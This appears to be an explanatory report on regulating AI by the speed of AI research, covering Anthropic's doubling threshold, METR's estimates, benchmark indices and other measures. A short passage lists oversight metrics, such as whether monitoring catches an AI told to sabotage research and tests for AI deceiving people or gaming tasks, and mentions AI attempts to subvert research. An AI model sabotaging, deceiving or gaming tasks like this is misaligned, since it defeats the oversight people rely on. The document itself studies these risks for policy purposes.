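# Rates of AI Research Progress as Regulatory Thresholds

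## What does it mean to regulate by the speed of AI research?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) usually apply once a system reaches a certain level of training computation or capability, such as being able to help someone build a weapon. A few rules and proposals are based on the speed of AI research instead. Under these, a company would have to file a report, undergo an audit or apply for a licence if AI research sped up, regardless of what its newest system could do.

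Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has already written such a rule for itself. Its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets a threshold at double the usual pace of AI progress, provided that AI's own part in the research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling. Past that point, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical activity in its AI development, take on ambitious security projects, and report on this work under outside review.

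On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter essay on the filing, noted that Anthropic based this claim on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend, but the call had been close for months. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way.

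Lawmakers could copy this rule into law, as they have borrowed from company frameworks before. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, counts such frameworks among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But Anthropic wrote the definition, holds the data, makes the forecasts and announces whether the threshold has been met, and it can rewrite the policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls version 3.0 a plan of action that rests on trust and contains nothing that amounts to a commitment. That can work for a voluntary rule, but a law has to bind companies that would rather escape it, and give companies and regulators a way to find out who is right when they disagree. Lawmakers would also need a reason to regulate by speed.

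### From research automation to lost time

AI research, also called AI research and development (AI R&D), is the scientific and engineering work that develops and improves AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Research automation is the use of AI systems to carry out some or all of this work. It can mean a chatbot that suggests hypotheses, and could one day mean teams of AI systems that do all the research. Some of this automation is already routine. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, found that the leading companies use their best models, often before releasing them to the public, to build the next ones.

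The argument for monitoring the speed of AI research is that automating research makes AI progress faster, and faster progress leaves people less time to prepare safeguards and adapt institutions. People dispute both claims, the first more sharply.

Toner and colleagues describe several ways the automation of AI research could proceed. AI might do a growing share of the research, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner, until progress explodes. The research might become just as automated but yield poor returns, so that capabilities level off. Human researchers might keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, and so remain central even if progress were rapid. Or the parts AI cannot do might hold back everything else.

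That last possibility takes its name from Amdahl's law in computer science. If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If AI automates half the work, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace. If it automates 80% of the work at ten times the speed, the pace rises about 3.6-fold, and it can't rise more than fivefold however fast the AI becomes. The formula covers only the pace of the work, and as Anthropic points out in its policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the progress.

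A more modest view is that automation only sustains the current rate of progress. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, considers this possible even if AI takes over all of AI research, because a shortage of computing power and diminishing returns to research effort could prevent a speedup. If each doubling of capability takes more effort than the last, steady progress requires a growing supply of effort. AI labour might provide that growth, and without it progress would slow.

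The evidence so far does not settle which of the two views is right. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a steeper trendline, while Epoch AI, which runs its own benchmarks, had found no recent speed-up as of August 2026. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR researchers with access to Anthropic's internal data concluded in November that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. This is the strongest sign of acceleration of the three, but it concerns only one company and does not by itself show what caused the faster pace. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say by how much.

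More data may not end the argument either. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, each camp could explain away the other's evidence. When AI fails at a task, people who expect slow progress see a lasting bottleneck, while people who expect fast progress see a software problem that someone will soon fix. This disagreement counts in favour of a rule tied to speed, because someone who expects a plateau can accept a duty that begins only if the pace of progress doubles, which they think will never happen. IFP makes a similar case for concrete thresholds as a basis for compromise. Such a compromise works only if the measure rarely triggers the duty by mistake.

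On the second link, Chan and colleagues observe that understanding a new technology and working out a response to it already take years, and that human institutions may not speed up along with AI. Some technical defences may not speed up either. In cybersecurity, defenders who get a new model early can find and patch holes before attackers have the same tool, but IFP notes that patching in advance looks much harder against an engineered virus. Anthropic has warned investors that it may develop models faster than it can build, test and introduce safety measures for them, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

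Faster research could also produce defensive tools sooner, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a visible speed-up might prompt policymakers to act. Whether less time means less protection therefore depends on what else speeds up. The argument seems stronger for institutions than for technical defenses, because AI may well write patches faster, but there is less reason to think it will shorten a legislative session or a public consultation.

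Automating research also carries a danger that doesn't depend on faster progress. As AI does more of the research, fewer people follow it closely enough to notice when something has gone wrong. A company could hand most of its research to AI, keep progressing on the same trend as before, and still lose oversight of what its systems were doing.

### Level, rate and acceleration

People often confuse three quantities when they discuss AI progress. The level is a measure's current value. The rate of progress is how much the measure changes per unit of time. Acceleration is a rise in that rate.

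The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. Suppose it is one hour and doubles every four months. It then doubles three times a year, which is 2³ = 8-fold annual growth. This rate is constant, so the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, though it bends upwards on an ordinary chart and people often call this acceleration. If the rate itself doubles, the horizon doubles every two months, or six times a year, and grows 2⁶ = 64-fold annually.

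| Time elapsed | Doubling every four months | Doubling every two months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 6 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 8 hours | 64 hours |
| 24 months | 64 hours | 4,096 hours |

Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly multiple, because one year then brings the growth that used to take two. Anthropic illustrates its own threshold with the same arithmetic, saying that if training computation and algorithmic efficiency together normally improve 9-fold over some period, doubling the rate means roughly 81-fold improvement. It is easy to double the multiple instead. If growth is normally 8-fold a year, or three doublings, doubling the multiple gives 16-fold growth, or four doublings, which is a rate only a third higher.

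The example also illustrates the main argument for watching rates as well as levels. A regulator who wants safeguards ready before the time horizon reaches 64 hours might set a warning at 8 hours. That warning comes twelve months ahead at the old rate, but only six months ahead at the doubled rate. If the safeguards take nine months to build, they would be ready three months early at the old rate and three months late at the doubled rate. The time between any two levels is the number of doublings between them multiplied by the doubling time, so anyone who sets a warning level implicitly assumes a rate, and can find out that the assumption has failed by watching the rate.

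For some dangers, the level of capability still matters more than how fast it improves. A model that can design a biological weapon is a threat even if it was developed slowly, while very fast progress from a low starting point may threaten no one. IFP's sketch of possible thresholds for managing automated AI research includes both kinds. One could concern how much capability improves over a period, and another whether an AI system has found an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. A rate measure is a poor substitute for other rules and works best as a check on the timetable behind them.

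### The parts of a trigger

A threshold is the value of a measure at which a rule begins to apply, and a trigger is the rule that imposes a duty when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic's threshold is a factor of two, and its trigger ties the company's plans for security, logging and reporting to that factor.

Nobody can observe "AI progress" directly, so every such rule relies on a measurable proxy, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon. A rule triggered by a doubling in the rate of progress also needs a baseline, the earlier or hypothetical rate with which the regulator compares the current one. A poorly chosen baseline can make the rule ineffective. If the regulator always compares this year with last year, three successive rises of 30% will each fall well short of the threshold, although together they make progress about 2.2 times as fast. A fixed baseline from the past avoids this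 problem but becomes outdated. A hypothetical baseline, such as the rate without any help from AI, comes closest to what people want to know, but no one can observe it.

Any trigger can produce false alarms, where the duty begins although the rate has not reached the threshold, and misses, where the rate has reached it but the duty does not begin. Lowering the threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better measure reduces both. METR's estimate of 1.97 is so close to a threshold of 2 that a small error in either direction determines whether the duty exists.

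How much an error matters depends on the duty. A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority something. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would create such a duty for internal models that have shown they can materially accelerate AI research, as IFP describes it, though the bill's threshold is based on what a model can do and sets no rate. An audit duty requires an outsider to inspect the records and reach an independent view, roughly as METR did at Anthropic, though METR was invited. A licence is the heaviest of these duties, because the company cannot go ahead without permission. A false alarm would take up some staff time under a reporting duty, but under a licence it could delay a year's main training run. A measure could therefore easily be accurate enough for reporting but far too unreliable for licensing.

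### Four tests

Before a rate of progress can carry any of these duties, it has to face four questions.

1. Can anyone measure the rate? Two competent people with the same data should arrive at roughly the same number. The trouble can start with the words: in April 2026 Anthropic had to clarify that its doubling referred to AI capabilities in aggregate, because readers could also have taken it to mean the productivity of researchers. Behind the words lies the choice of proxy, and Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric perfectly tracks research automation or its effects.

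2. Does the answer come in time? Anthropic has admitted to investors that in the past it failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Zinner explains why this is hard to avoid: by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done. A forecast comes sooner, but an outsider can hardly check it, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts out of public view.

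3. Does the rate track the risk? A good measure rises when danger is growing and stays put when it is not. Progress might double in skills that never leave the laboratory; some of the participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe doubted that AI built to do AI research would do well in other fields without costly new data. The opposite failure is a company that loses oversight of its automated research while its rate of progress stays flat.

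4. Does the measure survive use? Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control, and here the companies under the rule would supply most of the numbers. They might want to look slow to avoid a licence, or fast to impress investors. Even an honest company has reasons to keep the evidence to itself. As ETV Bharat reports, McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's heavy redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, and defended them on the ground that publishing what drives the speed-up would hand others a roadmap for going faster.

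## How is the speed of AI research measured?

No single metric captures the speed of AI research. Researchers can track the capabilities it produces, how people and AI systems carry it out, or the staff, computing power and money that go into it. Capabilities come closest to what Anthropic's threshold refers to, because they have a rate of progress. But the threshold counts a doubling only if AI plausibly accounts for much of it, and the rate alone doesn't show the cause. Evidence about the cause has to come mostly from inside AI companies, as percentages, headcounts and survey answers, and converting any of these into a speed takes some guesswork.

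### Capabilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks. A single benchmark is a poor measure of the speed of progress, because it registers improvement only between the weak models that all score close to zero and the strong ones that all score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. It uses 37 benchmarks, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*.

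The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues. Every model gets an ability *C*, and every benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is then

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score 50%. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Exam boards use the same technique, item response theory, to compare candidates who took different test papers. The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that models don't all need to be tested on every benchmark, as long as enough of them overlap on enough benchmarks to place all the models on one scale.

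Suppose the steepness is 0.1 and a new model is 15 points more able than the last one. On a benchmark that matched the old model's ability, the score rises from 50% to 82%. On a benchmark 30 points harder than the first, it rises from 5% to 18%. The index is designed to recover the same 15-point improvement from either benchmark.

The fit determines only the gaps between abilities, so Epoch AI has to choose the zero and the unit. It did so by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Calling one model twice as capable as another is therefore meaningless, but rates of progress can be compared, because a different zero or unit would leave their ratio unchanged. If progress runs at 15 points a year, doubling the rate means 30 points a year. This comparison assumes that a point near 160 represents as much progress as a point near 130. That assumption follows from the shape of the curve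 that Ho and colleagues chose and is hard to check independently.

Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index in September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5. It calculates the trend from the best score at each date. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data to December 2025, found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. A later update put the rise at 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026. Because the index is public, it is the easiest of these measures for an outsider to check.

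The main gap in Epoch's index is that it leaves out models that companies have not released. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its results can't be compared directly with Epoch's because too few scores link the two sets of benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that scores on Anthropic's version have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic had yet to release. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made that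 correction from public scores.

METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It said growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

METR's own measure, the time horizon, has a unit that is easier to grasp. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates how long the tasks would take them, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time:

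chance of success = 1/(1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is the steepness of the curve and *h* is the time horizon at a 50% success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that the stricter 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Tasks have to be almost eleven times shorter for the odds of success to rise from even to four to one, so each halving of task length multiplies the odds by only about 1.5. Because the odds change so slowly with task length, a modest improvement in them moves the horizon a long way. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 60% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, and its odds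 had risen by the same factor on other tasks, its 50% horizon would have doubled.

A few long tasks can therefore sway the result. METR said the upper limit of its estimate for Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data. In January 2026, it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Even so, its latest estimate is only a lower bound. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, close to the limit of what the existing tasks can measure.

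To get a rate, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives a doubling time. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(365/*d*) in a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) includes three such doubling times, all from the same table of models:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
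| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

All three calculations are correct. The horizon grew slowly in the early years and faster later, so a line through the whole period averages the two. A line that starts in 2024 leaves out the slow years, but it also has fewer models and less time behind it. For a threshold at double the old rate, this choice can decide the outcome. The 89-day pace is 2.2 times as fast as the 196-day pace and only about 1.5 times as fast as the 131-day pace. (METR has since lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and Anthropic now speaks of a doubling roughly every four months, or about 8-fold growth a year.)

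METR publishes the data behind its chart, so a critic can redraw the trend line from any starting date. The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. Most come from software engineering, which METR chose because success is clear and an AI agent can check its own work. Research also involves problems where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like, and the time horizon could grow quickly on software tasks while barely changing on those problems.

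#### Algorithmic efficiency

Capabilities can also improve without a research breakthrough because companies use more computation. Algorithmic efficiency is an attempt to separate research progress from the effect of added computation. Chan and colleagues define it by how much the computation needed to reach a fixed score falls each year. If this year's models need half as much as last year's, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by these efficiency gains.

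Estimates of the gains differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that, across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly 3-fold reduction a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimated that the computation needed to match the broader capabilities of earlier models fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

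The estimates differ partly because the methods measure different things. Accuracy at predicting text misses much of what developers gain from training a model further after its main run. Catching up can also be easy for reasons that don't improve the best models, such as when a small model learns from a larger one's answers. On a logarithmic scale, 16-fold growth is about 2.5 times as fast as 3-fold growth, and 60-fold growth is 3.7 times as fast. The methods thus disagree by more than the doubling that a trigger would have to detect. A regulator that always used the same method could tolerate this disagreement only if the method's bias stayed constant, and so cancelled out when comparing two periods, which there is little reason to expect.

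The efficiency gain from even a single invention can vary with the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that only bought more chips could therefore appear to have found better algorithms. Efficiency also measures the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance, which can keep falling while the best achievable performance doesn't improve.

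AI companies have most of the data needed for a better estimate, and in 2024 many of them stopped disclosing how much computation they used for their main training runs. An accurate estimate might also require them to train extra models that they don't intend to use.

### The work itself

If AI is speeding up research, it should be possible to see AI doing the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a prototype index of research automation. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI identifies a problem, develops a solution and deploys it with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the intermediate levels that currently matter, AL3 and AL4. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.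 At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. AI collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, and none of it had reached AL5. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without those records, and a new rating model might score the same work differently. The index may also undercount work that leaves few written traces, such as a conversation about what to try next.

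The index does not measure time saved, so the rise from 1% to 26% does not translate into any particular speed-up. A task also counts in full even if it has only moved from just under AL4 to just over it. By Amdahl's formula, research would go about 1.35 times as fast if AI did that 26% of the work instantly and left everything else unchanged. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the other work, or smaller, if supervising the AI takes nearly as long as doing the work.

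Epoch AI has proposed a shared catalogue of research tasks, such as "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next". The catalogue is modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what people do in each occupation. It could help make figures from different companies comparable, though Epoch AI does not think it would be enough to monitor automation.

OpenAI reports a milestone instead of a share. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that were four to eight hours long. A company that counted only unaided successes would therefore report much less automation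 from the same logs. Because a milestone happens only once, OpenAI would have to publish the underlying results regularly and keep the tasks comparable to produce a rate.

#### Lines of code

Code is easier to count. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The Decoder put the share at over 90%, counting scripts as well. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

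Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to infer the increase in research output from the increase in code, though he notes that some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. The inference is difficult because research takes more than code. If each project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, Amdahl's formula implies that researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their output, including code. They could produce eight times as much code only if coding had originally taken up at least seven-eighths of their time.

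Code did rise eightfold, so some part of that account must be wrong. Perhaps much of the new code adds little to research. Anthropic gives the example of Claude shipping over 800 fixes for a class of errors, which an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years and which people would otherwise have put off. Or perhaps code that is quick to produce can replace other kinds of work, so that a researcher runs ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one. The second possibility implies a much larger research speed-up than the first, even though the number of lines is the same in both.

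#### Asking researchers and timing them

Surveys can measure the speed of AI research by asking researchers to judge their work as a whole. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The Indian Express reports that by October, users of the most capable internal model estimated an average gain of around twelvefold, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

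Infobae notes that METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls, and because speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up a company by the same amount. The second reason would hold even if every answer were accurate. For example, running twelve times as many experiments would take far more computing power, and the colleagues who review the results would have no more time to do so. Chan and colleagues add that people may overestimate a new tool at first and then, once they are used to it, expect a larger boost before they call it meaningful. The results of a quarterly survey could therefore change even if the tool's effect stayed the same.

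There is also direct evidence that developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 developers with years of experience on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and the researchers chose at random whether to allow AI for each task. The developers expected beforehand that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

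This study has the strongest design of any measure discussed here, because randomisation separates the effect of AI from the difficulty of the task. But the result is old, since the developers used tools from early 2025. They also worked on projects they knew extremely well, and none of the work was research at a leading AI company. The study is good evidence against trusting self-reports, but it reveals little about how AI now affects the speed of Anthropic's researchers.

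METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Among developers who returned from the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. But many developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. The tasks where AI helps most were probably missing from the data, so METR thought the true speed-up was likely larger than its estimates. This problem will grow as the tools improve, because fewer developers will agree to work without them.

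Tests of AI on its own need no control group. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A separate Claude model judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

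Unlike almost all other measures, these tests could give some warning before the effects show up in the rate of progress. But an improvement from 3-fold to 52-fold on one exercise does not mean that research is 17 times as fast. Anthropic also picked the 129 moments because the human had chosen badly at each of them, so the 64% is not evidence that Claude has better judgement than its researchers.

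### Staff, chips and money

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics for research automation, and only compute efficiency directly tracks AI progress. Two more are test results, for AI alone and in comparison with people or mixed teams. They also suggest staff surveys and software that records how researchers spend their time. Another six concern oversight:

- whether monitoring catches an AI that has instructions to sabotage research
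- how models behave in tests of misalignment, such as attempts to deceive or to game a task
- how often AI systems try to subvert real research
- how many defects AI-generated work contains
- how large a part AI plays in high-stakes decisions
- which actions AI systems may take without human approval

None of the six would reveal faster progress. They matter for the separate danger that a company loses oversight of its automated research.

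That leaves three inputs, which appeal to regulators because companies already keep the records. The simplest is the number of researchers. If a small team with AI can do what a large one used to do, headcount should fall. But as long as AI still needs people for some of the work, human labour may become more valuable, and a company would then hire more researchers. Headcount could therefore rise for years as automation advances and fall only at the end. A funding squeeze could also make it fall at any time. Outsiders can make a rough count from LinkedIn, but separating researchers from product staff requires the company's own records.

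The distribution of compute is more informative. A company divides its chips between training models, running experiments, serving customers and running AI for its own staff. If the compute for staff use grows much faster than the compute for customers, the company is probably automating more of its own work. Comparing the two helps to separate automation from ordinary growth, although customer demand and investors also influence the split.

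Anthropic has begun to publish some figures of this kind, according to Mint. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety work; for AI-driven research alone, the share was about 12%. The figures are useful, but they do not show how internal use compares with customer use, and the sample week may have been unusual. Chan and colleagues rate the full breakdown as highly sensitive because competitors could use it to learn how much computing power a company has and how well the company uses it.

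Capital share reveals less to competitors. It is the percentage of total research spending, including pay, that goes to compute, and it should rise as AI takes over work from people. Suppose a company spends $8 billion on compute and $2 billion on everything else, a capital share of 80%. If chips become 25% cheaper and the company buys the same amount of compute, it spends $6 billion on compute and its capital share falls to 75%, which wrongly suggests that it has automated less. A single large training run would raise the share. To correct for chip prices and separate training from other uses of compute, a regulator would have to ask for most of the sensitive breakdown anyway.

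The price of compute may also provide some evidence of how fast algorithms are improving. Todd suggests that it should rise if algorithms are improving rapidly relative to the supply of chips, and he sees tentative signs that it might be rising. Anyone can look up market prices without a company's permission, but they also respond to everything else that affects the supply and demand for chips, so a rise could at most prompt a closer look.

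All of these process and input measures can fail badly when AI research is almost fully automated. If one human task, such as setting the direction of research, still held back the rest, the measures would show high automation while progress stayed slow. Chan and colleagues point out that if AI then took over that task, progress could speed up dramatically with hardly any change in the measures.

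### Combining the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) combined data about training, compute and unreleased models with staff interviews. According to Infobae, its estimate of a rough doubling covers well-defined tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. This range is wider than the interval around the benchmark index alone, presumably because METR also had to judge how well the benchmarks reflect real capabilities.

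Data on inputs helped identify the cause of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, was not responsible. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and no benchmark could have supplied that estimate. If the estimate is right, a rate of progress that doubled would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

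Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. Outsiders have even less evidence about other companies, since they depend almost entirely on what Toner and colleagues call "patchy, voluntary releases of information".

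| Measure | How it works | Latest value | Who holds the data | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECI | Fits model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale | 167 for GPT-6 Astra; 14 to 15 points a year | Epoch AI, publicly | Omits unreleased models; favours tasks that are easy to check |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI | Same method, with mostly internal benchmarks | 1.9 times the rate before October 2025 (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic; METR had access | Outsiders cannot recompute it |
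| Time horizon | Fits success against the logarithm of human task time | At least 16 hours for Mythos Preview; doubling in 89 to 196 days | METR, with public results | Mostly software tasks; rate depends on the starting date |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Tracks the computation needed for a fixed performance | From 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Companies, with partial public data | Methods disagree by more than a factor of two in the rate |
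| Anthropic's automation index | Rates AI's involvement in research from AL0 to AL5 | AI leads 26% of the work | Anthropic | Its own models make the ratings; no measure of time saved |
| OpenAI's research intern | Tests whether AI can do research tasks that take people days | OpenAI says it has reached the milestone | OpenAI | Many successes include human help |
| AI-written code | Counts merged code by author | Over 80% at Anthropic | Companies | Quantity says little about research value |
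| Staff surveys | Ask researchers how much more they produce with AI | About 12-fold in October 2026 | Companies | People misjudge their own gains |
| Developer trials | Allow or forbid AI at random, task by task | 19% slower in 2025; 4% to 18% less time in the follow-up | METR | Developers avoid working without AI |
| Tests on research tasks | Set AI a research exercise with a known goal | 52-fold faster training code | Companies and outside evaluators | No clear conversion into research speed |
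| Headcount | Counts researchers by team and seniority | No standard figure | Companies, with rough public estimates | Can rise or fall as automation grows |
| Distribution of compute | Divides computing power by use | 6% of Anthropic's research compute for safety in one week | Companies | Commercially sensitive; categories differ |
| Capital share | Divides research compute costs by total research spending | No standard figure | Companies | Moves with chip prices and large training runs |

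## Which rules already refer to a rate of AI progress?

So far, the only rules in force that depend on the speed of AI research are those AI companies wrote for themselves. An early proposal from outside the companies was more exact about measurement than any of these rules. Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, suggested treating any AI that could triple a company's rate of software progress as very dangerous. Software progress covers everything that improves AI without more chips, such as better algorithms, data, prompts and tools.

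Suppose the computation a company needs to train a given model has been halving every 12 months. At triple that rate, it would halve every 4 months, an 8-fold reduction in a year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year with no extra training computation. He thinks this pace would probably require AI that can automate more than three-quarters of research tasks.

A company that waited for the tripling might act too late, so Davidson adds two warning signs. The first is that the pace of software progress doubles, plausibly because of AI, so that three years of progress at the 2020 to 2023 pace happen within 18 months. The long window makes a lucky streak less likely to trigger the rule, but if AI is very likely the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough. The second is a test of, say, ten research tasks, in case the pace goes from double to triple with hardly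 any time in between. The tasks are chosen so that an AI that fails half of them could not plausibly triple the pace.

After either warning sign, the company would pause development unless it already had strong protections. These include an outside organisation that signs off on high-stakes decisions and security that can keep out a well-resourced state. If progress doubled for unclear reasons, the company would still pause while it looked for the cause.

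Davidson calls this a rough research note. Its weak point is measurement, because estimates of software progress differ widely. A company could measure progress better by applying one method to its own records, but Anthropic was founded in 2021 and has no records from the start of the baseline period.

### Anthropic's doubling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains a threshold for automated research that the company can cross in two ways. One is for its models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has several conditions:

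- Anthropic observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in aggregate AI capabilities.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant AI contributions to research.
- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff, more computation or general productivity.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

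The double comparison prevents a slow period from serving as the baseline. If an index normally rose 14 points a year but once rose 18 points a year over three generations, the threshold would be 36 points a year instead of 28. Automation only has to be a plausible explanation, which is a low standard of proof for the cause. The rule does not specify how large a share counts as "substantial".

Anthropic's example assumes that each year training computation normally grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress raises that yearly gain to 81-fold. In general, if the normal yearly gain is *g*, progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a yearly gain of *g*^*r*.

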